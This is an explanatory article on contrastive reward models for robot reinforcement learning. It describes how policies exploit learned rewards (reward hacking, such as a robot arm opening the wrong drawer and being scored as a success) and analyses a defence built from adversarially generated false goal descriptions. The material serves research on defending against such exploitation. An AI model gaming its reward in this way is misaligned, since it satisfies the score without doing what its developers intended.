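# Adversarially generated goal descriptions for training exploitation-resistant reward models

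## How a text goal becomes a reward and how a policy exploits it

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that number. The agent being trained is called the policy. Supplying the reward for a household robot is laborious, because either an engineer writes a formula for each task or a person watches and scores every attempt. A contrastive reward model takes less work. It compares a record of behaviour, such as a camera image or a video, with a goal description, such as "open the middle drawer", and computes a score for how well the two match. That score serves as the reward.

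The reward model's score is only an estimate, so a policy trained on it can learn behaviour that scores well without reaching the goal. One proposed defence uses a generator to write false goal descriptions that almost fit what the agent did, and trains the reward model to score them low. Whether this can work depends a good deal on where the scores come from.

### Embeddings and contrastive training

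An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input. The list works like the coordinates of an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A contrastive reward model has two such networks, one for images or video and one for text, and both produce arrows in the same space. The usual way to compare two arrows $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

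$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed.

Before training, the similarity between the embeddings of a picture and a sentence means nothing. In *Contrastive Representation Learning*, Le-Khac, Healy and Smeaton (2020) describe the remedy as learning by comparison, in which training pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes those of non-matching pairs apart. The best-known example is CLIP, an OpenAI image-text model on which much of the work on text-based rewards builds. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. A batch of $N$ pairs contains $N$ true pairings and $N^2-N$ wrong ones, which serve as negatives (training pairs labelled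 as not matching). A batch of 32,768 pairs therefore has over a billion negatives, which nobody had to write or choose.

The loss function, the quantity that training drives down, goes by the name InfoNCE, from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. For behaviour and goal descriptions it reads:

$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f(b_i),g(d_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f(b_i),g(d_k))/\tau\big)}$$

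Here $b_i$ is the $i$-th record of behaviour in the batch (for CLIP, an image) and $d_i$ is its matching description. The index $k$ runs over all $N$ descriptions in the batch, so the sum covers the one match and $N-1$ negatives. The functions $f$ and $g$ are the behaviour network and the text network. The temperature $\tau$ is positive, and a smaller value increases the effect of a given gap in similarity. CLIP learns $\tau$ during training, starting from about 0.07. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the matching description among the $N$. The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0.

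This is one half of CLIP's loss. *VeCLIP* (2023), a paper on enriching web captions, gives the same half for images. The other half compares one description with every image in the batch, and the full loss averages the two halves.

The loss can be low even when the model can't tell similar goals apart, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a video of a robot opening the upper drawer of a cabinet has a similarity of 0.30 to "open the upper drawer" and 0.10 to each of three descriptions from unrelated episodes. At a temperature of 0.07, the model gives the right description a probability of 0.85, and the loss is 0.16. If "open the middle drawer", with a similarity of 0.29, replaces one of the three unrelated descriptions, the same model gives the right description a probability of only 0.50, and the loss rises to 0.68. Randomly sampled captions will seldom include such a competing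 description of the same cabinet.

### From similarity to reward

Once trained, the two networks can score a pairing that never occurred in the training data. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this with almost no further machinery. Their reward for a simulator state $s$ is

$$R(s)=\mathrm{sim}\big(f(\psi(s)),\,g(l)\big)$$

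where $\psi(s)$ is the camera image of that state and $l$ is the goal description. The text network embeds the sentence once. The simulator runs, the images pile up in a buffer, CLIP embeds them in batches, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm takes the similarities as rewards.

Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on eight tasks, using plain descriptions such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". A human rater judged that it succeeded 100% of the time on five tasks and 64% of the time at putting its hands on its hips, but never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. The researchers attribute the failures they encountered to known weaknesses of the underlying models, including limited spatial reasoning.

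Exploitation does not occur in every run. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained agents in a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone, using a yes-or-no reward based on CLIP. The true reward rose with the learned reward throughout training. Their reward compared the goal description with others drawn at random from the list of tasks. They left descriptions written by a language model to future work.

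In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, by contrast, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that agents with similarity rewards did worse in three game-like environments than agents whose only bonus was for seeing something new. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the aim was to grab a key and escape the room, the reward model rewarded agents even for falling off cliffs. The researchers partly blame cosine similarity. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words and can be close together in the embedding space, though obeying them has very different results.

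### The wrong drawer

The running example comes from *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). A robot arm is told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but opens the upper one, and the reward model Robometer scores this about as highly as a success. Robometer is related to contrastive models but is not one of them, because it outputs a probability of success from eight video frames instead of comparing two embeddings. Contrastive models are prone to the same mistake. Only the choice of drawer is wrong, so the video still shows an arm, a handle and a drawer sliding out, which is nearly everything that separates a match from a random mismatch.

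A reward model can give a high reward to behaviour that does not meet the goal (a false positive reward) or a low reward to behaviour that does (a missed success). In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 made both errors on the same task. For the instruction to pull a drawer out, it gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer shut and 2 out of 5 to an attempt that opened it.

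False positive rewards harm learning more than missed successes do. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) corrupted a correct reward in each direction and found that learning suffered far more when failures randomly earned a positive reward than when successes went unrewarded. Huang and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they compared two flawed rewards. One gave nothing at a share of the states that deserved a reward, while the other rewarded every deserving state but also gave a small one-time bonus at undeserving ones, which hurt more. They concede that their tasks were long and offered few rewards, which may exaggerate the effect. Still, the asymmetry makes sense because a missed success only makes the policy search a little longer, while a false positive gives it a wrong place to stop.

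If false positive rewards are the worse error, one simple remedy is to require more confidence before giving a reward. *VLAW* (2026), which trains robot policies with the help of a learned simulator, found that its reward model gave too many false positives, so it counted an attempt as a success only when the model's probability for "yes" exceeded 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts. A threshold helps when failures score lower than successes, so it doesn't help with the upper drawer, which scores as high as the middle one.

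A policy can find an error that a test missed because training makes rewarded attempts more common. Suppose the goal is to open the middle drawer, and an untrained policy does so in 10 attempts out of 100, opens the upper drawer in 5, and opens nothing in the other 85. A reward model that rewards any opened drawer will be 95% accurate on this sample, and a developer who tests it there will report that figure. But a third of the attempts it rewards are failures. If training increases the rewarded attempts in proportion and eliminates the rest, the trained policy will open the wrong drawer one time in three, up from one in twenty. If the reward model also scores the upper drawer slightly higher than the middle one, enough training will shift the policy to the upper drawer entirely.

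That sample at least contained a few wrong-drawer attempts. Lee and colleagues point out that large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a test set drawn from them may contain none. Luo and colleagues state the general rule that, under mild optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent when its average score exceeds that of competing attempts. Most of a weak policy's failures are feeble and score low, so a confident wrong-drawer attempt only has to score higher than those. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a policy against Robometer, wrong-drawer openings rose together with successes.

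Exploiting a flawed reward is generally called reward hacking, though definitions vary. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) defines a proxy reward as unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. The paper proves that, across all stochastic policies, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. Practically any learned reward is therefore hackable in principle, so the definition is a poor guide to which ones are dangerous.

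Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead define hacking relative to an ordinary "base" policy. A reasonable proxy reward correlates with the true reward on the situations and actions that policy produces, but may be arbitrarily wrong about anything the policy seldom does. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. The drawer case would not count under this definition, because the robot also learned to open the right drawer more often. Here, hacking more broadly means raising the learned reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended goal, which includes the drawer case.

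### The proposed defence

If the trouble is that near misses seldom appear in the training data, the obvious move is to put them there. Nobody has to list them in advance, since the current reward model's own scores show where it is weak. Spelled out in full, the proposal is a loop:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does. One recording shows the robot opening the upper drawer.
2. Have a language model write many goal descriptions for each recording, and keep those that the reward model scores highly. Suppose "open the upper drawer", "pull out the top drawer" and "open the middle drawer" all survive.
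3. Check which of the survivors are false. A person can do this, or a second model, or a simulator that tracks the position of each drawer. Only "open the middle drawer" is false.
4. Add each false description to the training data as a negative for that recording.
5. Retrain the reward model, so that it scores the upper-drawer video low against "open the middle drawer".
6. Train the policy further on the new reward, and go back to step 1.

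The return to step 1 matters because the retrained model will have errors of its own, and the next policy will drift towards those.

Step 3 is delicate because the descriptions that a decent reward model scores highest are mostly true, so the filter in step 2 collects true paraphrases as well as false descriptions. *Hard Negative Mixing for Contrastive Learning* (2020) measured the same effect on photographs, with class labels that were not used in training. As the model improved, more of its highest-scoring negatives were pictures of the same class as the query. If goal descriptions behave likewise, the loop depends more on its checker with every round.

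Published work covers these steps separately. No known study runs all six together, with a policy in the loop and a contrastive model supplying the reward.

### Where negatives come from

Developers have four ways to obtain a negative. In each, they can either change the description and keep the behaviour (a description negative) or change the behaviour and keep the description (a behaviour negative).

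| Source | Description negative for a video of the upper drawer opening | Behaviour negative for "open the middle drawer" |
|---|---|---|
| Random | "Wipe the table", from another episode | A video of the robot wiping a table |
| Hand-written or staged | "Open the middle drawer", made by swapping one word | A staged attempt that opens the upper drawer |
| Mined | A false description already in the dataset that scores highly | A failed attempt from the robot's logs that scores highly |
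| Adversarially generated | A new false sentence, written to score highly with the current model | A new failed attempt by a policy trained to score highly |

*CWM* (2026) uses two of these. It trains a model to judge whether an action is feasible in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. Its training negatives are logged actions that did nothing, were refused by the simulator, or belong to another task. It also makes one-word edits, such as changing "heat the water" to "cool the water", but uses them only for evaluation. The paper grades its negatives as easy, medium or hard by type. Here, a hard negative is one that the current model scores nearly as high as a true match, or higher, whatever its type, so a one-word edit may or may not be hard.

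Lee and colleagues' method is closer to the proposal and produces negatives of both kinds. From a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, language models write other commands that the video satisfies only in part ("place pepper in the shelf") or not at all ("clean the pot on the stove"). The pipeline also cuts successful videos short while keeping the original instruction, and another model checks the labels. These negatives are not adversarial, because the pipeline produces them once, before training, and doesn't use the reward model's scores to choose them.

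The choice between changing the sentence and changing the behaviour matters because a policy has one fixed instruction and varies what it does, so the comparison it exploits is between videos. The upper-drawer video paired with "open the middle drawer" can serve as either kind of negative. It is a description negative if the loss compares it with a better sentence for the same video, and a behaviour negative if the loss compares it with a better video for the same sentence. Luo and colleagues recommend training on hard negatives that apply the same action to another object in the scene. They have robot executions in mind, which are most naturally behaviour negatives, whereas the loop above produces description negatives.

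### Two meanings of "false negative"

The term "false negative" has different meanings in the two literatures that meet in this subject. In contrastive learning, it is an error in the training data. *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation* (2020) uses it for a sampled negative with the same content as the example it is supposed to differ from, and warns that such pairs discard meaning and slow training. *A Survey on Data Curation for Visual Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses the term the same way and gives the same warning. In work on rewards, a false negative is an error in the model's output. Huang and colleagues use the term for a correct trajectory that goes unrewarded, and Lee and colleagues use it for the opened drawer that scored 2 out of 5.

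From here on, "false negative" means only a true match wrongly labelled as a negative in the training data, and "missed success" means a success that goes unrewarded. The two are easy to confuse partly because a false negative can cause a missed success. If the checker in step 3 wrongly marks "pull out the top drawer" as false of the upper-drawer video, it adds a false negative to the data. A model that learns from it may then give a low reward to a robot that has done what it was told.

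## What the training loss implies about hard and mislabelled descriptions

How much harm a mislabelled paraphrase does depends on how sensitive the loss is to it, which can be derived with calculus. The worked figures below are original, as are any derivations without a named source.

### How the loss divides its push

Write $S(b,d)$ for the similarity between a behaviour $b$ and a description $d$, and $P_k$ for the probability that the model assigns to description $d_k$ among the $N$ in the batch. Differentiating the InfoNCE loss for behaviour $b_i$, whose true description is $d_i$, gives

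$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial S(b_i,d_k)}=\frac{P_k}{\tau}\;\;(k\neq i),\qquad \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial S(b_i,d_i)}=-\frac{1-P_i}{\tau}$$

Training lowers the loss by pulling the match's similarity up and pushing each negative's similarity down in proportion to $P_k$. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derive the same gradients and point out that the pull on the match equals the sum of the pushes on the negatives. For any two negatives, $d_j$ and $d_k$, the ratio of the push on $d_j$ to the push on $d_k$ is $\exp\big((S(b_i,d_j)-S(b_i,d_k))/\tau\big)$, which for a fixed $\tau$ depends only on the difference between their similarities.

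As an example, the video of the upper drawer opening might have a similarity of 0.30 with "open the upper drawer", 0.28 with a second description and 0.10 with "wipe the table". At a temperature of 0.1, the model's probabilities are then 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07. The loss therefore pushes the second description's similarity down with a strength of 4.2, about six times the 0.7 for "wipe the table". The developer wants this strong push if the second description is "open the middle drawer". But if it is "pull out the top drawer", the push is just as strong and goes in the wrong direction, because the label is the only thing in the formula that distinguishes the two cases.

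Lowering the temperature makes this worse. The ratio of six becomes 13 at CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, and about 8,000 at 0.02. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) calls the trade-off a dilemma, because a low temperature separates embeddings better but makes training less tolerant of false negatives. As the temperature approaches zero, only the hardest negative counts, and a model that Wang and Liu trained on that limit learned nothing useful. As it approaches infinity, the loss pushes every negative away equally, and their model did clearly worse than with an ordinary temperature. The infinite-temperature version became competitive once they restricted the loss to the hardest negatives. So a contrastive loss seems to need some concentration on hard negatives, which also exposes it to mislabelled paraphrases.

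A few false negatives can matter even in a large batch. *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation* reports that classification accuracy rose by up to one percentage point in an experiment that dropped only the two most suspicious of the 8,190 negatives for each image.

### A bonus that description negatives leave in place

Suppose the reward model adds a bonus $c(b)$ to the score of a behaviour under every description, true or false. The probability of the matching description becomes

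$$\frac{e^{(S(b_i,d_i)+c(b_i))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{(S(b_i,d_k)+c(b_i))/\tau}}=\frac{e^{c(b_i)/\tau}\,e^{S(b_i,d_i)/\tau}}{e^{c(b_i)/\tau}\sum_k e^{S(b_i,d_k)/\tau}}$$

and the bonus cancels. The loss over descriptions is exactly what it was before, however large the bonus and however hard the negatives.

The bonus does affect the policy, though. In the table, the reward model ranks everything correctly at first, then gives the upper-drawer video a bonus of 0.25.

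| Behaviour | Score for "open the middle drawer" | Score for "open the upper drawer" |
|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opens | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Upper drawer opens, no bonus | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Upper drawer opens, with bonus | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The loss over descriptions compares scores within a row, where the right description still scores 0.20 higher. For a policy told to open the middle drawer, the relevant comparison is within a column, where opening the upper drawer now scores 0.35 and opening the middle drawer scores 0.30. A developer could add "open the middle drawer" as a negative for the upper-drawer video any number of times without changing this.

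Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, found the same gap in a related problem. They trained a model to match a state and action with the states that later followed, and used its score to choose actions. The score that minimises the InfoNCE loss contains an arbitrary function of the state and action, so the highest-scoring action need not be the most likely to reach the goal. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, make the same point about robots whose episodes end when they fall or crash. The argument also applies to goal descriptions if a recorded behaviour replaces the action and a sentence replaces the future state.

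The loss over descriptions does not prevent a trained model from having a large bonus, but that does not mean it will have one. A large bonus could come from pretraining, for instance if a clear view of the gripper raises the similarity to every sentence about robots.

Several designs remove the bonus, or at least penalise it. The most direct one adds behaviour negatives, so that the loss also compares videos under one description and rises when the wrong video gets a bonus. That comparison doesn't penalise a term that depends only on the description, but such a term can't mislead a policy whose instruction never changes. CLIP's loss makes both comparisons, and *Deep Clustering with a Constraint for Topological Invariance based on Symmetric InfoNCE* (2023) derives the best score under the two together, which is the pointwise mutual information, $\log\frac{p(b,d)}{p(b)\,p(d)}$, plus a constant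 that is the same for all pairs.

That result assumes unlimited data, and it doesn't fit adversarial descriptions well. A generated false description usually has no matching video, so it enters only the half of the loss that compares descriptions. The half that compares videos still uses only the videos in the batch, which will seldom include an attempt at the wrong drawer.

Pointwise labels also work. The model judges each pair alone, as a yes-or-no question, so a bonus that raises the score of a false pair increases the loss on that pair. Suppose the true description scores 2 and a false one −2, and the model converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function. The total loss on the two pairs is 0.25, and adding 2 to both scores raises it to 0.71. Eysenbach and colleagues' main method uses this kind of loss, and the score that minimises it has no free term. The drawback is that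 the yes-or-no version recovers the right probabilities only if the scoring function is flexible enough to absorb a separate normalising term for every input, as Ma and Collins (2018) prove in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*. The ranking version doesn't need this flexibility because it leaves that term free.

A developer who prefers InfoNCE can penalise the bonus directly. Eysenbach and colleagues penalise the squared logarithm of the summed exponential scores over random goals, with a weight of 0.01, which keeps the free term roughly constant. Li and colleagues keep this penalty in their system. *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (2023) notes that sampling many negatives also gives an estimate of the free term, which a developer could in principle subtract from the reward.

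The remaining option is to change the reward, not the training. If the reward is the softmax probability of the instruction among several descriptions, the bonus cancels in the reward just as it did in the loss. With the two descriptions in the table and a temperature of 0.1, the middle-drawer video gets a reward of 0.88 and the upper-drawer video 0.12, with or without the bonus. This method works only if "open the upper drawer" is one of the descriptions.

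Cosine similarity limits the bonus because no score can exceed 1, but the limit is loose. Suppose that all sentence embeddings have a cosine of 0.8 with some common direction and differ only in their other components. If a video's embedding has a cosine of $a$ with that direction, the shared component adds $0.8a$ to every description's score, and the gaps between descriptions are multiplied by $\sqrt{1-a^2}$. Raising $a$ from 0 to 0.3 adds 0.24 to every score and shrinks the gaps by less than 5%. The true and hard descriptions in the earlier example were only 0.02 apart, so a bonus far smaller than 0.24 could reverse a close comparison between two videos.

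### What the best score depends on

Even apart from the bonus, an InfoNCE score does not measure truth. It measures how much more often a description appears as a match than as a negative. To see why, suppose that labellers write description $d$ for behaviour $b$ with probability $p(d\mid b)$, and that negatives come from a distribution $q(d\mid b)$. Shuffle one match and $N-1$ negatives together. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate $k$ is the match is its ratio $p(d_k\mid b)/q(d_k\mid b)$ divided by the sum of these ratios over all candidates. InfoNCE is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these, so the best score is

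$$S^*(b,d)=\tau\log\frac{p(d\mid b)}{q(d\mid b)}+c(b)$$

Changing the negatives therefore changes the score that training aims for. When $q$ is the same for every input, Ma and Collins remove this dependence by subtracting $\log q(d)$ from the score during training. A correction for adversarial descriptions would need the probability of each sentence given the video. *Revisiting Energy Based Models as Policies* (2023) can compute the corresponding probability for its negatives because it trains samplers with tractable densities, such as normalising flows. We can also compute the probability a language model assigns to a sentence it wrote, but the filter and the checker then change the distribution, and nobody has a formula for the checker.

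As the generator's output approaches what labellers write, the ratio tends to 1 and its logarithm to 0 for every description, so the best score approaches $c(b)$ alone. In the limit, the model can do no better than guess, with a loss of $\log N$, and what it has learned about the differences between descriptions no longer helps lower the loss. Training with a generator but no checker could therefore cause the reward model to lose what it has learned.

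Including some true descriptions among the negatives does less harm than one might expect. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the negatives are true descriptions, in the proportions in which labellers write them, and the rest are false sentences that labellers never write. The ratio is then $1/\varepsilon$ for every true description and zero for every false one. With unlimited data, the model still separates true descriptions from false ones perfectly, even if most of its negatives are true.

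Real leaks will not keep those proportions. Labellers might describe upper-drawer videos as "open the upper drawer" 98% of the time, "pull out the top drawer" 1% of the time and, by mistake, "open the middle drawer" 1% of the time. If all three sentences reach the negatives equally often, the true paraphrase and the false description have the same best score, which is 0.46 below the standard wording at a temperature of 0.1. The paraphrase also loses score mainly on videos that satisfy it, where the error does the most harm, because the generator writes it for videos of the top drawer and hardly ever for videos of table-wiping.

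### How a better model contaminates its own negatives

Zhang and Stratos (2021), in *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation*, prove that, for a fixed model, the negatives that raise the loss most are the highest-scoring labels other than the designated one. They worked on entity linking, the task of matching a mention in a text to its entry in a database. A mention normally has one right entry, so every other entry is a safe negative. The upper-drawer video has many true descriptions, so an adversary that picks the highest-scoring negatives will choose the other true ones first.

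Suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidate descriptions, of which 50 are true, and the loop keeps those that the current reward model scores highly. If the model passes 90% of the true descriptions and 10% of the false ones, 45 true and 95 false descriptions survive. Without a checker, all of these become negatives, so 32% of the negatives are mislabelled. If a much better model passes 95% of the true descriptions and only 1% of the false ones, about 47 true and 10 false descriptions survive, and 83% of the negatives are mislabelled.

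The better model hasn't let through many more true descriptions. Its false ones have nearly disappeared, and those were the only ones worth having. In general, the odds that a survivor is true are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of true descriptions among the candidates, $t$ is the rate at which the model passes true ones, and $f$ is the rate at which it passes false ones. Any improvement in the reward model raises $t/f$. The developer can offset this by asking the generator for false descriptions only. If that cuts the true ones from 50 in 1,000 to 5, the better model's negatives are again 32% mislabelled.

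These counts understate the problem, because true descriptions also tend to score highest among the survivors. If true descriptions average 0.35 and false ones 0.28, then at a temperature of 0.1 the loss pushes on each true description about twice as hard as on each false one. The 32% of negatives that are mislabelled then account for about half of the total push.

A checker helps a lot at first. One that catches 90% of the true descriptions, and never discards a false one, reduces the weaker model's contamination from 32% to under 5%. The same checker leaves the better model's contamination at 33%, and would have to catch about 99% of the true descriptions to reduce it to 5%. These figures assume that the checker's mistakes are independent of the reward model's. If both are fine-tuned from the same image-text model, they probably misread the same paraphrases.

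### Weighting by hardness and correcting for the errors

*Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to make the loss itself compensate for mislabelled negatives, without anyone inspecting them. It addresses contrastive learning without labels and starts from two principles. A negative should belong to a different class from the example it is compared with (the anchor), and the most useful negatives are those that the current embedding places close to the anchor. Without labels, these principles conflict because the closest candidates are also the most likely to share the anchor's class.

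For the closeness principle, they weight each candidate $x^-$ for an anchor $x$ by its similarity:

$$q_\beta(x^-)\propto e^{\beta S(x,x^-)}\,p(x^-)$$

Here $p$ is the ordinary distribution of the data, and $S$ already includes the division by temperature. At $\beta=0$ all candidates count equally, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to harder ones. Robinson and colleagues prove that, when all negatives are true negatives, the loss approaches its worst case as $\beta$ goes to infinity. An optimal embedding for that worst case puts each class at a single point and spreads the points as far apart as possible.

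For the class principle, they estimate how much candidates of the anchor's own class contribute to the sum of exponentials, and subtract it. With $\pi$ now the share of the data in that class, the average over true negatives becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-\pi}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{q_\beta}\big[e^{S}\big]-\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\beta^+}\big[e^{S}\big]\Big)$$

where $q_\beta^+$ is the weighted distribution restricted to the anchor's class. In practice they approximate that restricted distribution with altered copies of the anchor, such as crops of the same picture. The method adds two lines of code and samples nothing extra.

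The correction needs a value for $\pi$, either guessed or estimated from labelled data. It also relies on altered copies that represent the class only roughly, and Robinson and colleagues show that this affects accuracy on image classification. Accuracy fell when they raised $\beta$ far enough, but when they drew the matches from the true class instead, it rose with $\beta$ until it levelled off. Their sentence experiments had numerical problems whenever $\pi$ was above zero, so they left the correction out. That isn't encouraging for a method that would have to handle goal descriptions.

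The formula also appears to undercorrect for contamination by false negatives, because it uses $\pi$ as the anchor class's share of the weighted distribution, when $\pi$ is the share before weighting. If the class makes up 5% of the data and its members get ten times the average weight of the others, its share after weighting is 34%. Subtracting only 5% leaves most of the false negatives in, and the shortfall grows with $\beta$. A developer who tunes $\pi$ by trial and error may compensate for some of this without knowing it.

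With few samples the subtraction can go too far instead. In the example with similarities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.10, suppose the description at 0.28 is a true paraphrase and $\beta$ is zero. The average exponential over the two negatives is 9.6, and half of the negatives are false, so $\pi$ is 0.5. The correction subtracts 10.0, half of the match's exponential, which gives a result below zero. An average of exponentials cannot be negative, so the published code substitutes a tiny positive number. The loss then pushes away neither the paraphrase nor "wipe the table", which is a true negative.

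Goal descriptions also violate the method's assumption that every item belongs to exactly one class. "Open a drawer" is true of both the upper-drawer video and the middle-drawer video, while "open the middle drawer" is true of only the second. No single grouping of sentences and videos into classes can correctly represent which descriptions are true of which videos.

A loop with a checker has better information, because the checker judges each sentence separately. The loop can drop a suspected paraphrase from the negatives or relabel it as a match. The paper on false negative cancellation compared dropping and relabelling on images. Relabelling gained more when the suspicions were correct (1.75 points of accuracy against 1.02), but was much more sensitive to errors. For a reward model, dropping looks safer, since relabelling a false description as a match would train the model to give false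 positive rewards.

### How the hardest negatives can collapse a model

A model can also fail by giving everything nearly the same embedding, which is an extreme form of collapse. The mathematics is clearest for the triplet loss, an older alternative to InfoNCE that compares one match with one negative. For a behaviour embedding $u$, a matching description $v^+$ and a negative $v^-$, the form in *A Decidability-Based Loss Function* (2021) is

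$$L=\max\big(0,\;\|u-v^+\|^2-\|u-v^-\|^2+\alpha\big)$$

The loss is zero once the negative's squared distance from the anchor exceeds the match's by the margin $\alpha$. *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful* (2020) defines hard negative mining as selecting the negative most similar to each anchor.

Early in training, the hardest negative is often closer than the match. If the squared distances are 0.3 to the negative and 0.5 to the match, and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.4. If all embeddings then shrink towards a single point by a factor $\lambda$, the loss becomes $0.2+0.2\lambda^2$, which is 0.25 at half size and 0.2 when they reach the point. The loss falls even though the model hasn't learned to separate the match from the negative. With a random negative at a squared distance of 0.9, the loss is already zero, and shrinking would eventually raise it. Normalised embeddings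 can't shrink, but they can all turn towards the same direction, which leads to the same loss of 0.2.

Once the embeddings coincide, training cannot separate them, because all three gradients of an active triplet are zero. These gradients are $2(v^--v^+)$ for the behaviour, $2(v^+-u)$ for the match and $2(u-v^-)$ for the negative. *A Fair Classifier Embracing Triplet Collapse* (2023) describes them as forces that weaken as two embeddings approach each other, and suggests that collapse results from an imbalance between attraction and repulsion.

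Mislabelled negatives favour collapse. If the labels are random, a "match" is on average no closer than a "negative", so the difference between the squared distances averages zero. No embedding can then have an average loss below $\alpha$, which a collapsed model achieves exactly. Xu, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem*, report that Levi and co-workers proved the stronger result that under randomised labels the best solution must be a collapsed one. A filter whose output is 83% mislabelled moves the labels towards this extreme without making them fully random.

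In practice, training on hard negatives often causes collapse, but not always. Xu and colleagues contrast two studies of image recognition. In the study of FaceNet, a face recognition system, mining the hardest negatives from batches of thousands produced collapsed models. Hermans and co-workers used batches of 72, saw no collapse, and found that the hardest negatives worked best. Xu and colleagues also prove that training on the hardest negatives is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to bringing the network close to one that separates the classes. Their proof assumes embeddings with a minimum spread in every direction, so it doesn't cover a model that is already collapsing.

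InfoNCE has some protection against collapse because an ordinary batch also contains easy negatives, and a collapsed model does badly on those. This protection weakens as the temperature falls. In Wang and Liu's zero-temperature limit, InfoNCE becomes a triplet loss with no margin, and a collapsed model reaches its minimum of zero. That may be why their model learned nothing. Filling the batch with easy negatives does not solve the problem, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Rethinking Deep Contrastive Learning with Embedding Memory* that a large store of them can itself make training collapse.

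Near-miss descriptions have a milder version of the same weakness. In InfoNCE, a negative $d_k$ contributes $\frac{P_k}{\tau}\big(g(d_k)-g(d_i)\big)$ to the gradient on the behaviour embedding, so its effect depends on the distance between the text network's embeddings of $d_k$ and $d_i$. Suppose "open the middle drawer" has a cosine of 0.95 with "open the upper drawer" and 0.2 with "wipe the table". The distance to the near miss is then a quarter of the distance to the unrelated sentence, which reduces the sixfold push from the first example to about one and a half times at the video network. Until the text network separates the two drawer sentences, the video network gets little training signal to distinguish which drawer moved.

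FaceNet avoids collapse with semi-hard mining, which selects the most similar negative that is still less similar than the match. Shrinking the embeddings then no longer lowers the loss. The rule would also exclude many paraphrases, which can score above the labelled description. But it would exclude every false description that scores above the true one, and those are the reward model's worst errors.

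## Hard negatives in image and document retrieval experiments

In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) introduced semi-hard mining while training a face recognition system on 100 to 200 million pictures of about 8 million people. Searching the whole dataset for the hardest negatives was infeasible, and they warned that mislabelled and badly photographed faces might dominate the results, so they searched within batches of about 1,800 faces. The hardest negatives in a batch could still collapse the model early in training, so they adopted the semi-hard rule. They give no figures for this collapse.

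Negatives that are too hard can cause a collapse, but so can a large store of easy ones. A developer whose reward model collapses after a round of adversarial descriptions should therefore check both the difficulty of the negatives and the number of easy ones.

### Photographs

Robinson and colleagues measured the effect of hardness by comparing their weighted loss with SimCLR, a standard method that treats two altered copies of a picture as a match and other pictures as negatives. With 510 negatives per picture, classification accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on STL10 and by 3 points on CIFAR100, two collections of small images. On STL10, their model needed 60 passes through the data to match the accuracy SimCLR reached in 400. On CIFAR10, accuracy rose slightly with few negatives but not with many. Their sentence embeddings matched or beat the baseline on five of six tasks and scored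 at least 0.6 points lower on the sixth.

Their weighting lowered the similarity of both true matches and negatives. The two groups overlapped less, which makes them easier for a classifier to separate. But a reward model with a fixed threshold for success would miss some successes until someone lowered the threshold.

*Hard Negative Mixing for Contrastive Learning* shows how much false negatives can reduce accuracy. Its baseline, MoCo-v2, compares each picture with a queue of about 16,000 others from 100 classes. Roughly 160 of those share the picture's class, so false negatives can make up at most about 16% of the 1,024 highest-scoring negatives. When the researchers used the true labels to remove every false negative, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 81.8%, closing nearly half of the gap to the 86.2% of a model trained directly on the labels.

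The same researchers made new negatives by mixing the embeddings of two hard negatives, or of a hard negative and the query picture. This raised accuracy from 78.0% to 79.0%, even though about 8% of the mixtures included a false negative. But accuracy fell by 10 to 30% in early trials that favoured the very hardest negatives for mixing. The method is also a poor fit for the proposed loop, because a mixed text embedding doesn't correspond to any sentence, so the checker in step 3 would have no text to check.

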